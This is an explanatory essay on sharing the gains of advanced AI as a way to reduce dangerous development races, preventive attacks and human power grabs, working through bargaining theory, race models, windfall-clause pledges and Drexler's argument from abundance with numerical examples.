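# Sharing the gains of advanced AI as a way to prevent races, conflict and seizures of power

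## What sharing AI gains means, and the dangers it is meant to reduce

Benefit sharing in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving others part of what the technology brings, whether money, access to the systems, or resources such as computing power. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports calls for it from the United Nations' AI advisory body, companies such as OpenAI and officials of the Trump administration, who have rather different reasons. Much of the discussion is about poorer countries that might otherwise miss out. A separate argument is that states, firms and influential people would have less reason to do dangerous things to get ahead of their rivals if they could count on a share of the gains whoever came out ahead.

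The argument for sharing the gains of AI starts from what the loser of a race expects. Many researchers think AI could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and soon afterwards superintelligence, which would be far more capable. Whoever got there first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. A party that sees a rival approaching such a lead, and expects nothing from the rival afterwards, has little to lose by gambling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Some people in the Cold War similarly preferred risking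 nuclear war to accepting defeat.

Those stakes fall only if states believe that the loser will receive a share of the gains. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth 0. If skipping a round of safety tests raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, skipping them is worth 10. If the winner has to give 30 of the 100 to the loser, winning is worth only 40 more than losing, and the same shortcut is worth 4. In the formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a suitable division of the prize means the race is no longer winner-takes-all.

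This argument does not depend on a decisive strategic advantage being possible, which is far from clear. Patell and Guest point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that the holder of such an advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. But governments act on what they fear, so a government that wrongly expected to lose everything would face the same temptations as one that expected this correctly.

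### Races, attacks and power grabs

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states cut safety or restraint in order to be first. It tempts the companies that build the leading systems and the governments behind them, because they are close enough to win. Developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so a careful competitor loses time. Rendall and colleagues add that racing makes rivals less likely to cooperate on safety research and more likely to keep secrets. But they doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and they take Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. The Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing even while they voice concern. Both accounts are consistent with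 a race starting because each side believes the other is already racing.

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models work as agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such agents now do much of the engineering behind new AI systems. According to the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Reports differ on where the gap is heading. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, whereas *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both figures could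 be right, because a lag of several months can amount to only a few points on a test. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories. A promise to share would therefore have to satisfy a rival that is close behind and has several ways of catching up.

A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The obvious candidate to launch one is a state that is falling behind and sees no way to catch up. It might try cyberattacks on the leader's AI programme or strike its data centres. Patell and Guest think that a government which feared for its country's survival might even consider an attack worth the risk of nuclear escalation.

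Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to think such an attack is unlikely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. They still worry about a crisis in which one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, and about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This complicates the case for sharing, because the usual proposal is for the leader to reassure the laggard. If the leader is more likely to attack, it too would need some assurance about its position once others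 had caught up.

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state or the world by a person or small group, here with the help of AI. It could tempt people who already control the AI systems or the government that oversees them, as well as the officials, officers, engineers and investors whose help they would need. A national lead does not protect against this, since an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the same reasoning to power grabs as to competition between states. They suggest that virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but that as it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will do more to keep and enlarge their power. Sharing the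 gains matters here mainly because of its effect on the helpers, since an official who will prosper anyway has less to gain by joining a power grab.

### What could be shared, and why

Dennis and colleagues, whose report comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, count as international benefit sharing any effort that helps AI's gains, whether economic or social, reach more countries or reach them sooner. They distinguish three forms, which correspond roughly to stages in the production of AI:

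- **Resources** are what developers need to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.
- **Access** means use of the finished systems, through applications, through interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model, or through the open release of models.
- **Proceeds** are money, for example a portion of company profits or of tax revenue, which could reach recipients as cash transfers, as equity or through a global fund.

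Each form of sharing has drawbacks. Sharing resources lets a country build its own AI, which also spreads dangerous capabilities. Access is easier to arrange but requires safeguards against misuse. Money gives the recipient the most freedom to choose, but Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the same report, expect significant hurdles in getting anyone to pay. Money also gives the recipient no part in developing the technology.

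Access may also be a weak incentive where the market already supplies it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. An offer of access would have to include something a rival could not download a few months later.

The GovAI report also gives three motives for sharing. The first is inclusive economic growth, since nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and AI's gains may reach them late or not at all. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading state might share to win allies, gain markets, or bring others into safety agreements by making benefits conditional on compliance. It might also share to reduce what Dennis and colleagues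 call the perceived costs of "losing" the race, and the argument about incentives falls under this reason.

Who should receive the benefits depends largely on the motive for sharing them. Sharing for growth or fairness favours the poor, while sharing to change incentives favours whoever could do the most damage. Existing pledges are aimed at poorer countries. The American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI promised $100 million for capacity building and access in developing countries, and China promises support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries through its Global AI Governance Initiative. Such programmes may be worthwhile, but few of their recipients could race for superintelligence or attack a data centre. Dennis and colleagues consider a case closer to the incentive argument, in which a dominant United States offers restricted, conditional benefits to competitor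 states to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests. They expect this approach to face greater political and security difficulties.

Sharing with a rival can also backfire. If the leader hands over particular AI technologies, the gap narrows and the laggard's chance of winning rises, so a state that would have stayed out of the race may decide to enter it. It therefore matters whether the leader shares benefits or power. Benefit sharing gives others part of AI's gains without much changing who holds power. Power sharing gives them technology, military capability or decision rights that do change the balance between giver and receiver. For example, letting others use a medical AI model that the provider monitors and can switch off is benefit sharing. Handing over the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that let anyone who holds them run it without permission, is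 power sharing, as is granting a veto over how the leader deploys its own systems.

Giving money can be a way of sharing either benefits or power. A yearly grant is a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver can never take back could buy chips, weapons or allies, and at some size it becomes a transfer of power. The distinction is useful even though it isn't sharp, because the two kinds of sharing suit different bargains. A government might accept benefits in return for adopting a safety standard. It would probably want power in return for giving up its own frontier AI programme, because otherwise it would have no way to respond if the payments stopped. The more an offer reassures the recipient, the more the leader has to give up, and the more the offer helps the recipient if it later decides to race.

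### Why some division beats fighting

The idea that sharing gains can keep the peace has a basis in the theory of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tried to explain why wars recur despite the losses they cause. If both sides know that fighting will destroy something, they should be able to agree beforehand on a settlement that resembles the likely outcome and avoids the destruction.

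Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins 60 percent of the time, and war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any share above 50 and B any share above 30, so both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. These divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs of war, measured against a prize of 1, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

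Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided finely enough. A dislike of gambling widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. This dislike is also why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both the United States and China to prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything.

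A larger prize has the opposite effect. If the prize grows to 1,000 while the costs of war stay at 10 a side, the range runs only from 590 to 610, which is a fiftieth of the prize instead of a fifth. If AI raises what a winner can take by more than it raises the damage of a fight, a peaceful division still exists, but there is much less room for error in finding it.

Rational parties can still fail to agree on a deal within this range, and Fearon gives three explanations. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If A privately puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and B puts its own at 60, A will hold out for 70 and B for 50, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI makes such errors more likely because nobody can count its capabilities the way inspectors count missiles. Rendall and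 colleagues describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often inaccurate.

Indivisibility means that the prize cannot be split, as when only one of two princes can take the throne. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, since states can add side payments, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Princes once bought and sold territory, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell (2006) shows that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements both sides would prefer to fighting, so the problem is again one of keeping agreements. Whether the advantages of advanced AI can be divided as easily as land or money is a separate question.

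A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Fearon argues that this problem causes preventive war, and that a shift in power is not enough by itself to explain it. Suppose A's AI programme will cut B's chance of victory from 40 percent to 5 within a few years. A can offer B a permanent 40 in return for peace, which today would leave both better off than fighting. But once the shift has happened, war is worth only 5 − 10 = −5 to B, so A could withdraw the whole 40 and B would still not fight. B can foresee this and may prefer to attack now, for an expected 40 − 10 = 30. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can break bargains in this way across several kinds of conflict, and a sudden leap to superintelligence would be an extreme case. The hardest question for the whole proposal is whether anything could hold a winner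 to its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse see room for a binding agreement only while neither side knows who will win, so on their view it would have to be made before then.

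## How a shared prize changes a race between developers

In Fearon's account, two sides bargain over a prize before anyone fights, whereas developers in an AI race need not attack each other. Each decides only how much care to take, and one careless winner can ruin everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave a simple mathematical model of this race, and later work on sharing has built on it.

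Each team in the model has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety is the probability that the AI works as intended. A team that wins at safety 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that hits every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

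Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the runner-up prefers to overtake whenever *es* is greater than *D*, and the leader has to lower its safety to *D*/*e* to prevent this. Only a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity *e* can be fully safe without being overtaken.

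If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, a fully safe leader would lose, because the runner-up could win at safety 0.8 for an expected payoff of 0.8, against 0.2 for staying behind. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, where the runner-up could win only at safety 0.05, which is worth no more to it than staying behind. The leader still wins, but with a 75 percent chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if the same leader had won at full safety, since the leader would have got 1 instead of 0.25 and the runner-up 0.2 instead of 0.05.

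Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse, so the runner-up will accept more danger to avoid it. Extra competitors raise the risk because they narrow the average gap between the two best teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is about 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to about 42 and 67 percent. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

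### Adding a pledge to give part of the prize away

In 2020 O'Keefe and others proposed a windfall clause, under which a developer pledges in advance to give away a set share of any extremely large AI profits. They originally wanted to distribute the gains more fairly. Any one firm is unlikely to earn such profits, so the pledge has a low expected cost when the firm makes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the enmity model to see whether it would also make the race safer.

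The winner now donates a share *t* of the prize to good causes. Developers may value those donations less than money they keep. Their dislike of donations, *w*, is measured on the same scale as enmity, so each unit donated is worth 1 − *w* to winner and losers alike. A successful winner gets (1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *w*), or 1 − *tw*. A loser gets (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) from what the winner keeps and *t*(1 − *w*) from the donations. Dividing both values by the winner's gives the same race as before, but with a smaller enmity of *e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*).

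With *t* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.2, enmity in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the leader's safety rises to 0.2/0.44, or 0.45. The table gives the expected payoffs for this and other pledges.

| Share pledged | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

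A winner that gives away half the prize comes out ahead. It values the outcome, including the donations, at 0.9 of the original prize, but its chance of getting anything nearly doubles. The smallest pledge that brings full safety in this example is 79 percent, which is also the pledge the winner would choose. In general, the smallest such pledge is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ws*), where *s* is the winner's safety without the clause and *w* is the fraction of value the winner loses on what it donates.

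How much the pledge reduces enmity depends on *w*. If developers considered the donations as bad as a disaster, *w* would be 1 and enmity would not fall at all. The pledge therefore has to fund causes that a losing rival values. For example, an American firm's pledge to fund American schools would do little to calm a Chinese competitor.

A winner could also pay the loser directly, which is closer to what most proposals for sharing between rivals describe. Suppose losing would otherwise be worth nothing, the lead is again 0.2, and the winner hands over 30 percent of the prize. The runner-up compares 0.7(*s* − 0.2) for overtaking with 0.3*s* for staying behind. The two are equal when safety, *s*, is 0.35, up from 0.20 without the payment. The winner's expected payoff also rises, though only from 0.20 to about 0.25. Full safety would require a transfer of about 44 percent.

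### When developers gain from joining

Bova and colleagues distinguish an early clause, which firms adopt before they know who is ahead, from a late one. Under an early clause that gives away the whole prize, no firm gains by cutting safety, so each can expect 1 − *w*. A firm should join if this exceeds what it expects from racing. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, a firm expects about 0.58 from racing, so it gains from joining if *w* is below roughly 0.4.

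Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms and the same enmity, each expects only about 0.33 from the race, and signing is worthwhile at any *w* up to about 0.67. Some firms would sign even though they would rather see a rival keep the money than see the chosen causes receive it, because an unrestrained race among five firms usually leaves a firm with little or nothing.

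Whether developers agree to a late clause depends on whether the leader gains, since the others gain whenever it does. A leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe has no reason to join, because it would only be giving money away. Any other leader can gain from some pledge as long as *w* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), which is never less than a half and is 0.8 in the example above. Bova and colleagues find that late clauses are often easier to agree on than early ones, though not in very hostile races. They conclude that firms that signed early would seldom want to leave once they learned their positions, although the leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge.

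That conclusion applies only until a developer wins. The winner then faces Fearon's commitment problem, because it can gain by breaking its promise to share. In the example, doing so would raise the value of its prize from 0.9 to 1. O'Keefe and others had already worried that a developer with enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

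If developers doubt that the winner will pay, the clause is weaker even before anyone breaks it. If they think a 50 percent pledge has only an even chance of being honoured, it affects the race like a 25 percent pledge, and the leader's safety in the example is 0.32 instead of 0.45.

The model also assumes the winner can divide the whole prize like money. Suppose money makes up only 40 percent of the value of winning, and the rest is control that the winner can't or won't hand over. Promising half the money would then share only a fifth of the prize, and safety would rise only to 0.30. The divisible part could be even smaller for states, which may care more about military position than profit.

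Bova and colleagues assume that the clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed. This protects the first signatories from being the only ones bound, but it also lets a single holdout block the agreement, a serious drawback in a field with dozens of Chinese laboratories as well as the American leaders. Unanimity may matter less once the firms' positions are known. In the example, if only the leader made the 50 percent pledge, its safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.40 and its expected payoff to 0.36, whereas if only the runner-up made it, safety would rise only to 0.26. The leader's pledge matters more because the runner-up decides how much risk to take based on what it would get if the leader won.

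The most important assumption is that a disaster would be shared. In this model, fear of disaster makes developers careful, and sharing the prize only reduces the temptation to take risks. A runner-up that thinks the danger is nonsense will cut its safety to zero as long as winning is worth even slightly more than losing, so the leader can win only at a safety of 0.2, with or without a pledge. A developer might also consider defeat worse than a disaster it expects to survive, which means an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case aside.

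### When fear of disaster restrains nobody

Even when developers fear a disaster, that fear may not restrain them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals deciding when to deploy an AGI that might cause a catastrophe. Each rival faces the same risk and would suffer the same harm whichever of them deploys, so the danger doesn't affect its choice between leading and following. In the enmity model the danger does affect that choice, because the runner-up has to take more risk than the leader to overtake it.

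Small shares achieve little here, although they helped a good deal in the enmity model. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has a one-half chance of being safe, and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, a developer gains by going first once a safe AGI is worth 20. Someone weighing the interests of both sides together would wait until it was worth 220. Guaranteeing the follower 30 percent of the prize raises the developer's threshold only to 50. Raising it to 220 takes a share of about 45 percent, and the required share gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse.

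If the prize were split equally, neither side would ever gain by going first. In the paper's analysis, this excess caution is acceptable because the benefits lost to delay are recoverable, whereas a catastrophe may not be. The paper also considers requiring the leader to deposit money, which it would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. Closing the gap with a deposit alone would require twice one side's loss from the catastrophe. No firm or state could post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin, so sharing is the more practical remedy, at least in theory.

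Sharing the prize does not change a developer's belief that its own AGI would be safer than a rival's, and that belief gives it a reason to go first. If it thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, then going first lowers its expected loss from 60 to 40. It still has this reason to go first even if it would receive half the prize for staying behind. Two rivals can both reason this way, and leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all given some version of this argument for taking part in the race.

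### Races in which the rivals could agree to stop

So far each developer has made a single choice, but real developers watch one another for years and can slow down if others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if everyone joined, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms in this position in *Racing to Ruin*. Every advance of the leading technology raises the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the danger passes once both have stopped for good. A firm that stops still earns money from what it has built, but it earns less as its rival moves ahead.

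If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite point. If firms find out only after a delay, the one that stops first lets its unaware rival keep gaining on it, and the danger continues in the meantime. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone, even though both would prefer to stop together and the race will eventually end in disaster.

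Distrust can be worse. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm may face a rival that would never stop, whatever it saw. If the firm thinks this too likely, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In their numerical example, disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average, and news of a stop after two. Racing is then the only equilibrium when a firm puts the chance that its rival is open to stopping below about 9 percent. Between 9 and about 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. These thresholds are low because disaster would arrive so soon that even a slim chance of the rival stopping too can make it worthwhile to stop. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also makes it more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped.

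In one of the paper's examples, two firms divide a prize, and each firm's share depends more or less strongly on who is ahead. When being ahead matters moderately, the firms may continue until the technology reaches a level of about 3.5. When they split the prize evenly regardless of who is ahead, with nothing else changed, they stop at about 1.0. But the calculation assumes that each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and an even split would not make stopping easier to observe.

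A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to pause and resume development. It starts from Amodei's September 2026 call for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the fastest possible speed of development, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If the rate of disaster beyond the safe level is constant, two firms cannot sustain pacing when that rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these two thresholds, the firms could end up either pacing or racing.

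Different ways of sharing have opposite effects in this model. Let *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and the rate of disaster be 0.9, which lies between the two cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If each firm passes some of its gains to the other, both rates fall, say to *α* = 1.5 and *β* = 0.5. The upper cutoff then drops to 0.75, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. If instead a government compensates whichever firm falls behind, so that *β* drops to 0.1 while *α* stays at 2, the lower cutoff rises to 0.95. Pacing then breaks down, because firms that barely hurt each other by racing have less reason to avoid it.

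In the enmity model, by contrast, anything that makes losing less bad makes the race safer. The results differ because Armstrong's teams compete for a fixed prize, whereas these firms' profits keep growing as they race. This seems a good reason to fund a share from the leader's gains rather than from public money.

Sharing profits between the firms does not prevent a race when both would earn more by racing than by pacing. Two evenly matched firms would pay each other equal amounts, so their profits when both race would not change. Racing can be more profitable for both even when the danger is unacceptable to everyone else, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Sharing with the public as well would not change the firms' incentives unless it also took away part of what they gained by racing.

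Secrecy also limits what a shared prize can do. Companies have stronger models in-house than the ones they release, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay before release makes pacing harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A shared prize would make such a lead less valuable, but someone would still have to detect it.

The effect of monitoring depends partly on whether developers can respond to what they learn about each other. In the enmity model, Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams in that model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the newer models, a firm can reward restraint that it observes. Even so, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic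 Risk* finds that reliable verification calms the early stages of a race but may set off a sprint at the end, when a laggard learns that its rival is about to finish. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that the laggard has less to lose if its rival finishes first.

### How many developers have to share

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took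 part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list four policies: consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious entry by a public developer. They do not list dividing or taxing the prize, but their reasoning suggests that sharing it might give a firm something to gain from a rival's success, and so a reason to stay out of a race that it expects to end badly. Sharing would not make catastrophe less likely if the remaining firms carried on as before. It also would not fix a shortage of resources for safety. When there are few firms, giving each of them more to spend can reduce the risk.

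A crowded field also makes direct payments less effective. In the earlier example, a transfer of 30 percent to a single loser raised the leader's safety from 0.20 to 0.35. If four losers split the same 30 percent equally, the runner-up receives 7.5 percent, and the leader's safety rises only to 0.22. Donations to a cause that every developer values, as under the windfall clause, avoid this problem because each loser benefits from the whole sum. Payments may also intensify a race by attracting new entrants who hope to qualify for a share.

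Under complete sharing, all developers would pool their profits. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with a benchmark in which firms maximise their joint profit. Relative to that benchmark, a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are closely correlated. But competing firms can also wait too long, in order to learn from a rival's experiments. A generous payment to followers would presumably make firms more inclined to wait. The extra delay would be welcome if the technology were very dangerous, but harmful if it were not.

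More competitors do not mean more danger in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but additional ones make the players less reckless. Whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. In that model, a sharing agreement would have to offer enough to change the most reckless developer's behaviour, and satisfying only the cautious ones would achieve little.

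## Why great abundance might make fighting for more a poor gamble

The race models take the size of the prize as given. If advanced AI made the world many times richer, a party with a reasonable share might have little use for a bigger one. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this case in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, arguing that the prospect of vast new resources should bring rivals' goals closer together. He developed the point in a 2024 essay with the same title. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

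Drexler imagines two parties who each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other is left with 30 percent of what it started with, so each has good reason to fear the other's greed. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that gets only 10 percent still has 200 times what it started with. At that scale, Drexler argues, getting a substantial share matters much more than getting a larger one. A grab for 90 percent would also provoke resistance, and he thinks this risk makes it worse than aiming for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

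### What a failed grab would cost

Drexler illustrates this with logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. Raising a party's share from half of the total to 90 percent then adds 0.59 to its utility (the natural logarithm of 1.8), however large the total is. If the total grows from 1 to 1.5, a party that peacefully keeps its half goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and gains 0.41, which is less than the extra share would add. If the total grows a thousandfold, its half goes from 0.5 to 500 and it gains 6.9, so a party that fights for the extra share may be risking a gain nearly twelve times as large as the one it is fighting for.

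Fighting makes sense for a party only if its chance of success is above ln(0.5*T*/*F*)/ln(0.9*T*/*F*), where *T* is the new total and *F* is what the party keeps after a failed grab. The table gives this threshold for two possible outcomes of failure.

| New total | Chance needed if failure returns the party to 0.5 | Chance needed if failure leaves it 10% of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 73% |
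| 10 | 80% | 73% |
| 100 | 89% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 73% |

Growth discourages fighting here only if a party that fights and loses misses out on the growth. If the loser would still get a tenth of the new total, everything it could win or lose grows in proportion, so the chance of winning it needs to justify fighting stays the same.

A war that wrecked the chip factories and data centres would put the growth at risk. A quick, bloodless seizure of control might not, and attempting one would be more attractive if the attacker could count on the winner's generosity after failing. A party that would get 5 percent of the new total even after a failed attack would need only an 80 percent chance of success in the thousandfold case, instead of 92 percent. So a guaranteed share makes losing a race less frightening, but also makes a failed attack less damaging to the attacker. Payments that stop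 if the recipient attacks would avoid this problem.

Whether fighting is worthwhile also depends on what the winner can keep. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two rivals who repeatedly dispute the same prize and have to pay for arms as long as both survive. A fight destroys part of the prize once, but the winner never has to arm or share again. In this model, a larger prize favours peace if the cost of arms stays the same, because a fight then destroys more. Rivals who care more about the future have more reason to fight, because the winner's advantage lasts.

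They tested this on 72 students, who could split 100 points in each round or fight for them. Fighting cost 30 points in the first round. When the game lasted a single round, the students chose to fight 27 percent of the time, although splitting paid more on average. They fought 63 percent of the time when each round had an even chance of leading to another, and 66 percent when that chance was 75 percent, by which point fighting paid more on average. The students took home only about $30 each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when they could lose everything. But it supports the idea that a lasting advantage can make a destructive fight attractive, and an advantage in superintelligence might last a very long time.

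Research on civil wars gives another reason for caution. *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) examines the common idea that poor countries have more civil wars because people there give up little by fighting. In the paper's model, this does not explain why poor countries fight more, because the winner also gains less, but it can explain why wars follow sudden falls in income. A slump reduces what people give up by fighting now without reducing what the winner can expect later. The years just before an AI boom could be similar, since a war would damage an economy that was small compared with the wealth the winner expected.

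### How quickly wants level off

Growth could still discourage fighting if wants level off faster than the logarithm assumes, but a party would have to become more cautious as it gets richer. If it is instead twice as averse to risk as the logarithm implies at every level of wealth, the 73 percent in the table becomes 90 percent, however large the total. But if nothing beyond 200 units is of any use to a party, half of 1,000 already gives it everything it wants. Winning 90 percent would add nothing and a failed grab that left it with 100 would make it worse off, so no chance of success short of certainty would justify the attempt.

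Drexler concedes in his 2024 essay that the logarithm does not fully capture his argument. A logarithm puts the same value on going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as on going from $100 million to $200 million, and he thinks most people would care far more about the first. He argues that leaders who decide before the growth arrives would compare 500 and 900 from where they stand today, so the difference would look small. This is plausible, but once they had grown used to being rich, a division that everyone welcomed beforehand might start to look unfair.

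Some experimental evidence suggests that people become easier to satisfy when the stakes are high. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in Indian villages with sums that differed by a factor of 1,000, the largest being about a year's income. People were less likely to reject a given percentage when the sum was larger, and at the highest stakes they rejected one of 24 offers. Proposers also offered smaller percentages as the sums grew. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (2013), a questionnaire study, also found both effects, although people still seldom accepted less than 20 percent.

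So abundance may make the weaker side more willing to accept a small share, but it may also make the stronger side offer less. The comparison with war is loose, because a player who refuses an offer always gets nothing, while a state that refuses one might fight and win.

### Insurance before anyone knows who will win

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that uncertainty about who will build superintelligence is a related reason to share. They compare this uncertainty to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Since extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot, most parties should want a kind of insurance that passes some of the winner's gains to everyone else. They think this applies to power too, since most people would rather be sure of controlling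 their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

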